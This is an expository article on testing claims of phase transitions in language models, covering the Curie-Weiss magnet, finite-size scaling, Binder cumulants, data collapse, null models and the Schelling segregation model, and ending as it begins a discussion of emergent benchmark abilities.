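# Testing for phase transitions and critical exponents in the behaviour of language models

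## What a phase transition is and what would count as one in a language model

A phase transition is a change in the collective behaviour of a system with many interacting parts that happens at a specific value of an external condition. For example, water freezes at 0°C, and a bar of iron loses its magnetisation above a certain temperature. Physicists developed the theory, but its definitions refer only to large numbers of parts and the probabilities of their joint states, so researchers have also applied it to other systems, recently including large language models. These programs write text by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

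Claims of phase transitions in language models come in four kinds. Some concern parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that small models lack certain abilities that large ones have, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition, where accuracy rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. Others concern sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of the next token is. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2026) reports a transition between repetitive and incomprehensible text near a temperature of 1. A third kind concerns group size. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) reports that groups of agents, each run by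 a language model, practically stop reaching agreement beyond a critical number of members. The fourth kind concerns the prompt or the task, with a sharp change at a particular strength of a cue or level of difficulty.

Much of this literature uses "phase transition", "emergence" and "threshold" almost interchangeably, but they mean different things. Emergence, as Krakauer and colleagues use the word, means that a system has a new and simpler description at a larger scale, as a fluid does compared with its molecules. It need not be abrupt. A critical point is "not merely a threshold" (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026, *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*); it requires singular behaviour in an infinite system. A worked example shows what that means.

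### The Curie-Weiss magnet

The Curie-Weiss magnet, named after the physicists Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss, is about the simplest system that has a phase transition, and Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013), in *Curie-Weiss magnet*, solve it in full. It consists of N spins, each of which points up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Every spin interacts with every other, and a pair has lower energy when its two members point the same way:

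E = −(J/N) × (sum of sᵢsⱼ over all pairs), with J > 0.

At temperature T, the spins follow the Boltzmann distribution, in which an arrangement with energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Low temperatures favour arrangements of low energy, and high temperatures make all arrangements nearly equally likely. The distribution depends on J and T only through their ratio, β = J/T. The average of the spins, m = (s₁ + … + s_N)/N, measures agreement. It is 0 when equal numbers of spins point up and down, and ±1 when all spins point the same way. De Marzo and colleagues use the same equations, with "yes" and "no" in place of up and down, to describe a group whose members answer under the influence of the overall tally.

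To find m, hold all spins but one. The remaining spin has a Boltzmann weight of exp(βm) for up and exp(−βm) for down, so its average value is

(exp(βm) − exp(−βm)) / (exp(βm) + exp(−βm)) = tanh(βm).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1. Since every spin is in the same position, the average for one of them must equal the average for all:

m = tanh(βm).

The solutions of m = tanh(βm) are the values of m where the line y = m meets the curve y = tanh(βm). At the origin, the line has slope 1 and the curve has slope β. When β is below 1, the curve is flatter than the line and meets it only at m = 0, so there is no agreement. When β exceeds 1, the curve starts out above the line for positive m, then flattens because tanh never exceeds 1, and crosses the line at a positive value of m. By symmetry, they also cross at the corresponding negative value. The solution m = 0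 still exists but is unstable. The stable solutions are 0 at β = 0.9, ±0.17 at β = 1.01, ±0.50 at β = 1.1 and ±0.86 at β = 1.5.

This derivation takes a shortcut, since it treats the average of the other spins as a fixed number. Counting avoids the shortcut. Many more arrangements have m near 0 than near ±1, while the energy favours ±1. Putting the two together, the probability of a given m is proportional to exp(N × [S(m) + βm²/2]), where S(m) is the logarithm of the number of arrangements with that m, divided by N. The most probable m is where the bracket has zero slope, which happens when

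½ ln((1 − m)/(1 + m)) + βm = 0.

This is m = tanh(βm) again, in the form that *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) gives. Near m = 0 the bracket behaves like a constant minus (1 − β)m²/2, so m = 0 is a maximum for β below 1 and a minimum for β above 1. Because the bracket is multiplied by N, the probability concentrates more tightly around the maxima as the magnet grows, and the equation for m becomes exact only in the limit of infinite N.

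### The definitions, taken from the magnet

The control parameter is the quantity the experimenter varies, here β. The order parameter is the measured quantity that differs between the two phases, here m. The critical point is β = 1.

Just above it, m is small and tanh x is close to x − x³/3. Substituting this into the equation gives

m ≈ √3 (β − 1)^½ / β^(3/2).

Close to the critical point the denominator hardly changes, so agreement grows as the square root of the distance β − 1, and quadrupling the distance doubles the agreement. The power ½ is a critical exponent, the power of the distance with which a quantity grows or vanishes as the system approaches the critical point.

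A second quantity with an exponent is the susceptibility, the size of the order parameter's fluctuations scaled by system size:

χ = N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨m⟩²),

where the angle brackets stand for averages over many observations. Spins that do not interact have χ = 1 at every N. For β below 1 the curvature of the hilltop gives χ = 1/(1 − β) in a large magnet, which is 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99. It diverges at the critical point, with exponent 1. Above the critical point the formula needs some care. A finite magnet then has two equally likely summits, and an average over runs that ended up and runs that ended down produces a huge χ that records only the difference between the runs. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, meets the same problem with language-model agents on a grid, and replaces ⟨m⟩ by ⟨|m|⟩ to remove it. (That version also divides by the sampling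 temperature.)

The exponent ½ does not depend on J or on what the spins represent. Van der Waals's nineteenth-century theory of fluids has density in place of magnetisation and gives the same ½, as Kadanoff (2009) recounts in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. Van der Waals also knew that a power of about one third fitted measurements on real fluids much better. Systems that share their critical exponents despite differing in detail form a universality class. The Curie-Weiss magnet and van der Waals's idealised fluid belong to one class, and real fluids belong to another. Measuring an exponent on a language model is useful because a match would connect the model's behaviour to a known class. Exponents that vary from one language model to the next count against a shared class, as De Nobili argues.

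The transition at β = 1 is continuous, because m grows from zero without a jump. The same magnet also has a discontinuous transition when a field h favours "up" equally for every spin, so that m = tanh(βm + h). If β stays at 1.5 and h is lowered slowly from a positive value through zero, the stable m falls to +0.86 and then jumps to −0.86. Physicists also call discontinuous transitions first-order and continuous ones second-order. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) defines the two through the free energy per part, a function built from the logarithm of the sum of all Boltzmann weights. At a first-order transition, this function has a kink. At a second-order transition, it has a slope everywhere, but its second derivative does not exist at one point.

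A field that stays on eliminates the continuous transition. With h = 0.1, the magnet has m ≈ 0.61 at β = 1, where m would be 0 without a field, and m varies smoothly with β over the whole range. Kochmański and colleagues note that even an arbitrarily weak field removes the critical point. A crossover replaces the transition. This is a change between two regimes that can be steep but stays smooth however large the system becomes. Crossovers are a problem in testing language models because a model whose training makes it favour the word "yes" over "no" has a built-in field. De Nobili found that such a preference outweighed the influence of neighbouring agents in all three models tested, and attributes the transition-like curves to it.

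### Why the system must be infinite

Strictly speaking, no magnet with a finite number of spins has a phase transition. Kadanoff's argument starts from the sum of exp(−E/T) over all arrangements of the spins, which determines every average. For N spins, the sum has 2^N terms, each a positive and smooth function of the temperature and the field. A finite sum of such terms is also positive and smooth, so its logarithm is smooth. Only an infinite sum can have a kink or a jump. At a meeting in 1937, physicists could not agree on this point, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

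Water freezes even though a bucket of it holds a finite number of molecules. Hohm points out that the number is about 10²⁵, which makes the smooth curve so steep that it is a jump for practical purposes. There is some dispute about whether a transition strictly requires an infinite system. *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) concedes that this requirement is not a rigorous theorem and that theories of transitions in finite systems exist. The dispute matters less here because experiments on language models involve tens or hundreds of agents, or texts of about a thousand tokens, which is nowhere near 10²⁵. Evidence for a transition has to come from how the curve changes as the system grows.

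One steep curve is not enough to identify a phase transition, because a spin that interacts with nothing can produce the same shape. A single spin in a field h has the average tanh(h), a smooth S-shaped curve. In the Curie-Weiss magnet at β = 1.5, the average of 100 interacting spins follows roughly 0.86 × tanh(86h) as the field passes through zero, which looks abrupt. But a single spin that responds 86 times more strongly to the field follows tanh(86h), which is the same curve apart from its height. The two cases differ only in how they change as the number of spins grows. With 10,000 interacting spins, the switch happens over a range of h a hundred times narrower, and the range keeps shrinking as more spins are added. With 10,000 independent copies of the strongly responding spin, the average is still tanh(86h).

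Small systems can also appear ordered when they are not. If 50 agents each answer by tossing a fair coin, the average of |m| is about 0.11. That number shrinks roughly as 1/√N as the group grows, so here too, measuring at a second and a third size shows whether the order is real. The equation m = tanh(βm) can't make this distinction because it doesn't include N, and it would place a transition at β = 1 even in a group of five. Kadanoff calls the prediction of transitions in small systems a "grave failure" of this type of theory.

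### Temperature and size in a language model

Language models have a setting called temperature, and the name is more than a metaphor. For each token a in its vocabulary the model computes a score z_a. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_a(T) = exp(z_a/T) / (sum of exp(z_b/T) over all tokens b).

Hohm observes that this is a Boltzmann distribution with −z_a as the energy. Suppose there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 2. The higher-scoring token has probability 0.88 at T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, and at very high T all tokens become almost equally likely.

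The correspondence holds for one token at a time, but not for the text as a whole. Kühn and Rosenow stress that adjusting each next-token distribution generally gives different texts from raising the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T, as a physical temperature would. Results about magnets at temperature T therefore do not automatically apply to language models.

Each p_a(T) in the formula is smooth for T above zero, and the probability of a text is a product of such factors, so the average of any measured property over texts of a fixed length is also smooth in T. If a transition exists, it must appear as the texts get longer. Longer texts may not be enough, because a deployed model reads only a limited stretch of preceding text, its context window. Suppose the window slides along an endless text and every token always has a nonzero probability. The process then has a finite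 number of states and can reach any state from any other, which makes its long-run averages smooth in T. A true singularity would require the window to grow together with the text. In practice, experimenters look for a change in behaviour that sharpens as texts get longer, over the lengths they can reach. Concluding that a transition exists is therefore an extrapolation, as it is for water.

All this depends on what "size" means, and work on language models uses the word in three ways. One is text length, the number of tokens. Nakaishi and colleagues label each word of a generated text with its part of speech, keep the first N labels, and compute N times the variance of the share of, say, proper nouns. This is the magnet's susceptibility with words in place of spins. If the susceptibility levels off as N grows, distant words are nearly independent, and if it keeps growing in proportion to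 N, the texts have long-range order.

The number of agents in a group can also be varied. De Marzo and colleagues used groups of 10 to 1,000 agents and estimated β for each model and group size from how often an agent adopted an opinion at a given level of support. Their claim is about a critical group size, but group size cannot be both the control parameter and the quantity that goes to infinity. In the Curie-Weiss picture the critical point is at β = 1, which is different from a finite number of agents at which agreement becomes unlikely.

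Parameter count differs from text length and group size, which count interacting parts that a user can add or remove while the model stays the same, even through a commercial interface. Changing the parameter count means switching to another model from another training run, possibly with other data and another recipe. A plot of performance against parameter count therefore compares separate systems, and it lacks what made the magnet's curve informative, a size that grows while everything else stays fixed. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, report a threshold at about 7 billion parameters across models from 0.5 to 32 billion. Parameter count can at most be the control parameter there, and the system size would still have to be something else, such as the length of the generated texts.

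### Power laws without a critical point

Parameter count also causes confusion about exponents. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss L, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls as a power of its number of parameters P. Hohm quotes their formula, L ≈ (P₀/P)^0.076, with P₀ about 8.8 × 10¹³. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore reduces the loss by about 16%. Sun and Haghighat list this 0.076, along with similar figures for the amount of data and computation, as "critical exponents", and remark that in physics such exponents are almost synonymous with phase transitions.

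That inference does not hold. A critical exponent describes behaviour near a particular value of the control parameter, and its formula contains the distance from that value, which is β − 1 in the magnet. The loss law instead contains the parameter count P itself. No finite value of P is special in this law, and none separates two phases.

Power laws also arise from ordinary causes. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive a power of one third for both training time and model size from general features of the models, such as the strong nonlinearity of the softmax formula and the crowding of many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. Their derivation doesn't involve a critical point, though they use the term "universality class" for models with the same loss exponents. Their formula also includes a constant for the loss that remains at any scale, which can make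 a fitted slope much smaller than the underlying power. If the part of the loss that can still shrink with model size makes up a quarter of the total, a straight line through the total on logarithmic axes has a slope of about one third times one quarter, or 0.08. A slope fitted over a limited range of sizes is called an effective exponent, and it may not describe data outside that range.

Kühn and Rosenow studied a case closer to generated text. They built an artificial language whose sentences grow from a branching tree, and sampled from its exact probabilities at many temperatures. The statistical dependence between two tokens fell off as a power of their separation at every temperature tested, with no sign of a special temperature. The decay follows a power law because dependence decays exponentially with the number of branchings between two tokens, and that number grows only as the logarithm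 of their separation.

### Changes during training

Some of the sharpest reported changes happen during training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and report an abrupt shift from fragments to whole words, which appeared in its vocabulary statistics but not in the loss curve. Nakaishi and colleagues repeated their temperature measurements on partly trained versions of a model and found that the dependence on text length appeared only after roughly a hundred training steps.

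In these studies the control parameter is the amount of training, which is fixed once a model is finished. Changing the prompt or sampling temperature doesn't alter it. Testing for a phase transition in training therefore requires saved intermediate versions from a single training run, or a new run with measurements along the way. Someone with access only to a commercial interface has neither. Successive commercial releases are not a substitute, because they can differ in data, parameter count and method as well as in length of training.

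## How an exponent is estimated from systems of different sizes

Finite-size scaling is the standard way to infer the behaviour of an infinite system from measurements on finite ones. Near a continuous transition, the critical exponents determine how the measured curves change with system size. Physicists developed the method on simulated magnets, some of which they can also solve exactly, so they know a good deal about how it fails.

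The usual test case is the Ising model. Its spins sit on a grid and interact only with their nearest neighbours, whereas in the Curie-Weiss magnet every spin interacts with every other. A grid in d dimensions with L spins along each side has N = L^d spins. For a text, d = 1 and L is the number of tokens.

### The scaling form

Spins that are close together tend to agree, and the correlation length ξ is the distance over which this tendency fades. In an infinite system, ξ diverges at the critical point as |t|^(−ν), where t = (T − T_c)/T_c is the relative distance from the critical temperature T_c, and ν is a critical exponent. Sandvik (2010), in *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems*, extends this to finite systems by assuming that a finite system behaves like an infinite one until ξ becomes as large as the system's linear size L.

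The susceptibility χ of an infinite system diverges as |t|^(−γ). Since |t| is proportional to ξ^(−1/ν), χ is proportional to ξ^(γ/ν). In a finite system, the growth stops when ξ reaches L, which leaves a peak of height

χ_max ~ L^(γ/ν),

where ~ means "proportional to". The peak sits where ξ equals L, at a distance of about L^(−1/ν) from the critical point. The range over which the system switches between phases also narrows as L^(−1/ν). (To see the peak, one has to use the version of χ with ⟨|m|⟩ in place of ⟨m⟩.)

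In an infinite system the order parameter m vanishes as |t|^β_m. Physicists write this exponent as plain β, but that letter already stands for the coupling of the Curie-Weiss magnet. For finite systems,

m(t, L) = L^(−β_m/ν) f(t L^(1/ν)),

where f is a smooth function that is the same for every size. At the critical point t is zero, so m falls as L^(−β_m/ν). Further into the ordered phase, f grows as the power β_m of its argument, L cancels out, and m no longer depends on size.

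The Ising model on a square grid has β_m = 1/8, γ = 7/4 and ν = 1. Doubling L therefore makes the susceptibility peak 3.4 times as high, halves the width of the transition and lowers m at the critical point by 8%. In Sandvik's simulations, the average of m² approaches a nonzero value below T_c as L grows. Above T_c it falls as L^(−2), or 1/N, as it would for independent coin tosses. It falls more slowly, as L^(−1/4), only at T_c.

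Many experiments with language-model agents show every agent the overall tally. Such a group has no distances and no L, so N itself has to serve as the size. Near the critical point of the Curie-Weiss magnet, the logarithm of the probability of m is about −N[(1 − β)m²/2 + m⁴/12], apart from a constant. Substituting m = u/N^¼ turns this into −(1 − β)N^½u²/2 − u⁴/12, where N appears only in the product (1 − β)N^½. The scaling form is therefore

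m = N^(−¼) f((β − 1)N^½),

so the transition narrows as N^(−½) while the susceptibility at the critical point grows as N^½.

At a discontinuous transition, the peak height grows as L^d and the width shrinks as L^(−d), or as N and 1/N. These powers may appear only in large systems. Sandvik simulated a two-dimensional magnet with competing interactions and a weakly discontinuous transition. The peak of its specific heat, which measures fluctuations of the energy, grew with a power of about 1.2 up to L ≈ 64 and only then began to steepen towards the expected 2. Someone who simulated only grids up to that size would have mistaken 1.2 for a critical exponent.

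### Finding the critical point with the Binder cumulant

Using the scaling form requires a value for T_c. The Binder cumulant provides one without any knowledge of the exponents:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²).

In an ordered system, m is close to either +m₀ or −m₀, so ⟨m⁴⟩ equals ⟨m²⟩² and U = 2/3. In a large disordered system, m follows a bell curve around zero, so ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩² and U = 0. For N tossed coins, U is exactly 2/(3N). At the critical point, both averages scale with powers of L that cancel in the ratio, so U is the same at every size. Curves of U against the control parameter get steeper as L grows, and the curves for different sizes cross near the critical point. Some physicists, including Sandvik, multiply U by 3/2 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

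In small systems, the crossing only approximates T_c. Beach, Wang and Sandvik (2005) derive how it drifts with system size in *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections*. If the two sizes keep a fixed ratio as they grow, their crossing approaches T_c faster than L^(−1/ν), and so faster than the susceptibility peak does.

The height of the crossing also gives some information, but it depends on the geometry. *Critical Binder cumulant and universality* (2013) cites 0.611 for the square Ising model when opposite edges of the grid are joined. *Critical Binder cumulant of two-dimensional Ising models* gives 0.396 for free edges. The relevant comparison for a group in which everyone sees the tally is the Curie-Weiss magnet, whose value is 0.27.

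All of this assumes that positive and negative m are equally likely, but language models often prefer one answer. If agents ignore each other and answer "yes" 60% of the time, their average m fluctuates around 0.2. These fluctuations shrink as the group grows, so U rises from 0.14 at N = 10 to 0.44 at N = 100 and 0.64 at N = 1,000. By this measure the group looks increasingly ordered, even though the agents do not interact.

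### Data collapse and how to measure it

If the scaling form holds, plotting m L^(β_m/ν) against t L^(1/ν) puts the data for all sizes on a single curve, f. This is called data collapse, and it doesn't require knowing f in advance. The estimates are the values of T_c and the two exponents that minimize the scatter of the points around a single curve.

*Fluids with quenched disorder* (2010) notes that a collapse can look good over a range of parameter values, which makes judging it by eye unreliable. The paper instead divides the difference between the curves by the random scatter. In *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, Bhattacharjee and Seno interpolate between the rescaled data points for one size and measure how far the data for the other sizes lie from the resulting curve. They repeat this with each size as the reference and average the distances, which gives zero for a perfect collapse.

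*autoScale.py* (Melchert, 2009) describes a program that measures the squared distance between the curves in units of the measurement error, so S near 1 means that the curves agree as well as their error bars allow. Melchert tests it on percolation, where each site of a grid is filled at random with probability p, and a connected cluster spans the grid once p is high enough. Using grids with L = 128, 256 and 512, the program estimated the critical point as 0.59269 ± 0.00007 and 1/ν as 0.748 ± 0.007, with S = 0.74. The exact value of 1/ν is 0.75. Melchert advises using at least three sizes and restarting the search from several guesses, because it can get stuck at a poor solution.

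Collapse has three free parameters here, however many sizes there are, so it is informative when ten curves fall onto one. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) uses a stricter test, with no exponent to adjust. It studies small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on artificial languages with varying numbers of properties to learn. Theory predicted that the amount of training before an abrupt improvement grows as the square root of the number of properties, so the paper divided the training time by that square root and checked whether the curves collapsed.

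### Small sizes and error bars

The scaling form is exact only for large L. In small systems there are corrections, and the usual remedy is to multiply by an extra factor:

χ_max ~ L^(γ/ν) (1 + aL^(−ω)),

where a and ω are two more parameters. Yuan (2026), in *Critical Ising Model on the Periodic Cubic Lattice*, fitted the uncorrected form to three-dimensional Ising magnets with L from 4 to 20 and got γ/ν = 2.045, where the accepted value is 1.964. The accepted ω for this model is about 0.83. If a were −0.5, the slope would be 2.045 near L = 8 and 1.977 near L = 64, so corrections of quite ordinary size can explain the discrepancy. Yuan's 2.045 is an effective exponent.

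An estimate with small error bars can still be wrong. Beach and colleagues warn that data can be "shoehorned into collapse" with the wrong parameters, and give an example from the same magnet with L from 4 to 14. Without corrections, the best collapse put T_c at 4.500 ± 0.002, almost six error bars below the accepted value of 4.5115. With corrections, they got 4.5114 ± 0.0002, but their ν of 0.625 ± 0.001 was still five error bars below today's value of 0.630.

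A simple check is to refit without the smallest size and see whether the exponent changes. Sandvik did this for the square Ising model. With L from 64 to 512, the mismatch per degree of freedom was 0.9, where about 1 is expected, and the exponents were ν = 0.9985 ± 0.0011 and γ = 1.750 ± 0.002. Adding L = 32 raised the mismatch to about 2 and made the estimate of T_c three error bars too high. If the exponents drift as one removes sizes, one should report the drift. This check is harder to apply to language-model experiments, because with only three sizes, removing one leaves little to fit.

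Random error is easier to handle and can be estimated by bootstrapping, which means drawing runs at random from the original data, with replacement, until there are as many as before, then repeating the entire fit. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted exponents form an interval. Beach and colleagues obtained their error bars this way, and *Deep learning lattice gauge theories* (2024) does the same for exponents from data collapse. The resampled runs should be independent, such as whole texts or whole group discussions. Tokens from the same text and agents from the same group influence each other, so resampling them one by one makes the interval too narrow. The interval doesn't include error from corrections to scaling, since every resampled dataset contains the same small systems.

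### Alternatives to a power law

A straight line on logarithmic axes is weak evidence for a power law when the sizes cover a narrow range. Suppose a susceptibility doubles from 2.3 to 4.6 between sizes L = 10 and L = 100. Three formulas fit both values: a power law proportional to L^0.30; the logarithm of L, which grows without limit but more slowly than any positive power of L; and 5.18L/(L + 12.5), which levels off, as at a crossover. At L = 32, halfway along the logarithmic axis, they give 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7, so measurements must be accurate to a few per cent to tell them apart. At L = 1,000 they give 9.2, 6.9 and 5.1, which are easy to distinguish. It is therefore better to fit each formula to the smaller sizes and test its prediction at the largest size than to compare how well the formulas fit all the sizes.

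A logarithm is a realistic alternative to a power law. The specific heat of the square-lattice Ising model diverges logarithmically, and Bhattacharjee and Seno found that its data for different system sizes collapse poorly when scaled with power laws but correctly when scaled with logarithms.

At a Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless (BKT) transition, the correlation length ξ grows as exp(b/√|t|), faster than any power of 1/|t|. Setting ξ equal to L shows that the width of the transition shrinks only as 1/(ln L)². The width falls by a factor of 4 between L = 10 and L = 100, which looks like L^(−0.60), and by a factor of 2.25 between L = 100 and L = 1000, which looks like L^(−0.35), so data from either range alone could pass for a power law. *Many-Body Localization in the Age of Classical Computing* (2024) reviews the study of disordered quantum systems, which has the same problem because only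 modest sizes can be simulated, and concludes that BKT and power-law scaling are unlikely to be distinguishable when sizes span less than two orders of magnitude. Few experiments on groups of language models exceed that span.

The formula that collapses the data better is not always the right one. In *Finite-Size scaling analysis of many-body localization transition in quasi-periodic spin chains* (2021), the power law collapsed the data better than BKT scaling did. But the power-law fits gave ν values of 0.54 and 0.87 for two measured quantities, and theory requires ν to be at least 1.

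In *First numerical observation of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition in language models*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2024) applied these tools to text. Their "language model" is a toy grammar, far simpler than a neural network, that grows strings of symbols with longer-range interactions than ordinary grammars have. Text length is the system size, and the order parameter is how much one symbol dominates. The Binder curves crossed, and the susceptibility kept growing with text length at every temperature below about 1, so they call it a BKT transition. They also collapsed the data with an ordinary power law, and the fitted ν rose as they changed how often the text grows. Since a BKT transition has no finite ν, the fitted value is best treated as an effective exponent.

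### Two processes without a transition

A null model is a simple process with no transition, used to check what results an analysis gives in that case. Two null models cover most of the ways a data collapse or a sharpening curve can mislead.

S-shaped curves can be made to collapse onto one another even when there is no transition. Suppose that at sizes 10, 100 and 1,000 the share of correct answers follows 1/(1 + exp(−(x − c)/0.5)), where x is the control parameter, the midpoint c is 2.0, 2.3 and 2.9, and the width is always 0.5. The curves don't get steeper as the system grows, so there is no transition. But if we subtract each curve's midpoint from x and divide by its width to get a new variable u, all three curves become 1/(1 + exp(−u)) and collapse perfectly. They would also do so if the widths were 0.5, 3 and 0.1, because the procedure removes any differences in midpoint and width.

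Even S-curves with different formulas nearly coincide when each is rescaled by its own midpoint and slope. The logistic curve above and the cumulative bell curve, suitably stretched, differ by less than 0.01 everywhere. Fitting a separate midpoint and slope to each of twelve curves takes 24 free parameters, whereas finite-size scaling takes three. A collapse of this kind is therefore not evidence for a transition. Evidence would have to come from fitted widths that shrink as a power of the system size and midpoints that converge.

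The other null model does give a sharper transition in larger systems. N people (or N copies of a model) answer independently, each saying "yes" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the majority decides. A coin toss breaks ties. For N = 1, the probability of a "yes" decision rises from 10% to 90% as x goes from −2.2 to +2.2, a width of 4.4. For larger N, the share of "yes" answers near x = 0 has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√N) and an average that rises with slope ¼, so the 10% to 90% width is about 5.1/√N.

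| N | 10–90% width of the majority decision | χ of the independent answers at x = 0 | χ of the Curie-Weiss magnet at its critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 1 | 37 |

(χ here is N⟨m²⟩, since the average of m is zero in both cases.)

Although no answer influences any other, a straight-line fit to the four widths on logarithmic axes gives an exponent of 0.48, or 0.51 without N = 1. The curves collapse onto one another when plotted against x√N, with one shared midpoint and one exponent, and the decision becomes a perfect step in the limit of infinite N. The exponent doesn't distinguish these independent answers from an interacting system, because it is also ½ for the Curie-Weiss magnet and for the square Ising model, where L^(−1) equals N^(−½).

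The table's last two columns show the difference between the independent voters and the magnet. The voters' average answer follows the same smooth curve at every N and its susceptibility stays at 1, while the magnet's susceptibility grows as √N. The tally therefore has to be recorded, not just the majority decision. Reducing the answers to a majority decision of +1 or −1 is enough to make N times the decision's variance equal N at the midpoint and its Binder cumulant equal 2/3 everywhere.

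*Phase-Transitional Scaling* (2025) proposes treating some emergent abilities of language models as phase transitions. Its abstract, the only part publicly available, describes each ability by an S-curve with a threshold and a sharpness. It reports that this shape held in 47 of 48 comparisons across 12 abilities, and that curves from different architectures collapsed onto one another, with 94% of the variance explained.

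An S-shape in 47 of 48 cases is expected for any score that starts near its minimum and ends near its maximum, with or without a transition. The strength of the collapse as evidence depends on how many parameters were fitted to produce it. If each curve had its own threshold and sharpness, the result is the fixed-width null model again, and the abstract doesn't specify whether each curve did. Explaining 94% of the variance still leaves typical errors of 7 percentage points if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A phase transition requires sharpness to increase with system size, but the abstract attributes sharpness to training dynamics and mentions no quantity that serves as system size.

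The S-curves reportedly predicted data outside the fit four times as accurately as power laws did, and this is the only claim that provides some evidence. But a score with a maximum of 1 can't follow a rising power law for long, so almost any bounded curve should predict better. If the results are right, they support using S-curves to forecast scores in practice, but they don't distinguish a transition from a crossover.

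### A well-tested absence: the Schelling model

Showing that a transition is absent requires the same measurements, as in the Schelling model of segregation. Agents of two types live on a grid, and an agent moves to a random empty site if the share of its neighbours of its own type is below a tolerance T. As T rises past about 0.27, the population goes from mixed to segregated over a narrow range. In 2009 Gauvin and colleagues reported exponents close to those of the square Ising model, from grids with L up to 60.

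Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, repeated the measurement with L = 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320, at 50 tolerances with 50 runs each. In the standard version with eight neighbours, the midpoint stayed between 0.271 and 0.278 at every size. The susceptibility should grow as L^1.75 in the Ising class, but its fitted exponent was −0.015 ± 0.086. Rifaki tried values of ν from 0.3 to 3.0, and the collapse kept improving up to the end of the range, so there was no best ν. The Binder curves crossed only roughly, at heights that changed from one pair of sizes to the next.

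The variance of the segregation index fell as L^(−2.02 ± 0.09), as it does when distant parts of the grid are independent. Rifaki compares 2.02 with the Ising value of 1.75, but 1.75 is the exponent for the susceptibility, which is the variance multiplied by L². The variance of a critical Ising magnet falls only as L^(−0.25), so the disagreement is far larger than the paper's comparison suggests. Fitting the growth of segregation above the midpoint gave an exponent of 0.306 ± 0.011, within two error bars of the three-dimensional Ising value of 0.326. This match is weak evidence of a transition, because the model is two-dimensional and shows no other sign of one, and fitting a power law to a single curve always gives some exponent.

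Short chains of departures also explain the missing transition. When an agent leaves, some of its former neighbours become dissatisfied and leave too. Near the midpoint, each departure causes about 0.37 further ones on average, so a chain averages about 1/(1 − 0.37) = 1.6 departures. A critical system would have chains of all lengths, which requires each departure to cause one further departure on average. Rifaki disturbed settled grids 2,000 times at each tolerance, and the chain lengths agreed with this formula to within 15% for tolerances up to 0.325.

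The evidence is weaker for larger neighbourhoods. With 80 neighbours per agent, the variance at T = 0.347 rose between L = 40 and L = 80 with a power of +0.81 (bootstrap interval 0.50 to 1.18), which looked like strong critical growth. Adding L = 160 and L = 320 changed the power to −2.70. Rifaki attributes this to the midpoint moving with L, so that at this tolerance the L = 40 grid was still mixed while the L = 80 grid was already segregating. The same objection applies to the two larger grids, because the midpoint at L = 160 is 0.341, so at T = 0.347 they are past it, where a small variance is normal.

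For neighbourhood radii from 3 to 6, the Binder curves for L = 40, 80 and 160 did not cross within the range of tolerances tested. Rifaki describes their common plateau at 2/3 as the disordered limit, but 2/3 is the value for an ordered system, and the plateau here is on the segregated side. With 80 neighbours, the midpoint of the curve, where U = 0.5, moved from 0.362 to 0.348 to 0.341 as L increased. Rifaki counts this drift against a critical point because it has not stopped. However, the shift halved from 0.014 to 0.007 when L doubled, as it would if the midpoint were converging as 1/L.

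Finally, the transition broadened where Rifaki expected it to sharpen. The steepest slope of the segregation curve fell from 97.5 to 39.1 as the neighbourhood radius increased from 1 to 6. But all of these slopes come from grids with L = 40, and finite-size scaling predicts sharpening with L, not with the radius. With eight neighbours, the curves did get steeper as L grew. The evidence against a transition in that version is that the susceptibility stayed flat over a sixteenfold range of L.

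## How scoring and training can create a jump in benchmark results

The debate over sudden abilities in language models began in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of cases from published benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a fixed scoring rule. On an arithmetic benchmark, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero up to 13 billion parameters and those of Google's LaMDA models up to 68 billion, and then both rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues called this pattern a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that nobody could have foreseen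 from smaller systems. Their definition is much weaker than the physicists' because it doesn't involve a system size.

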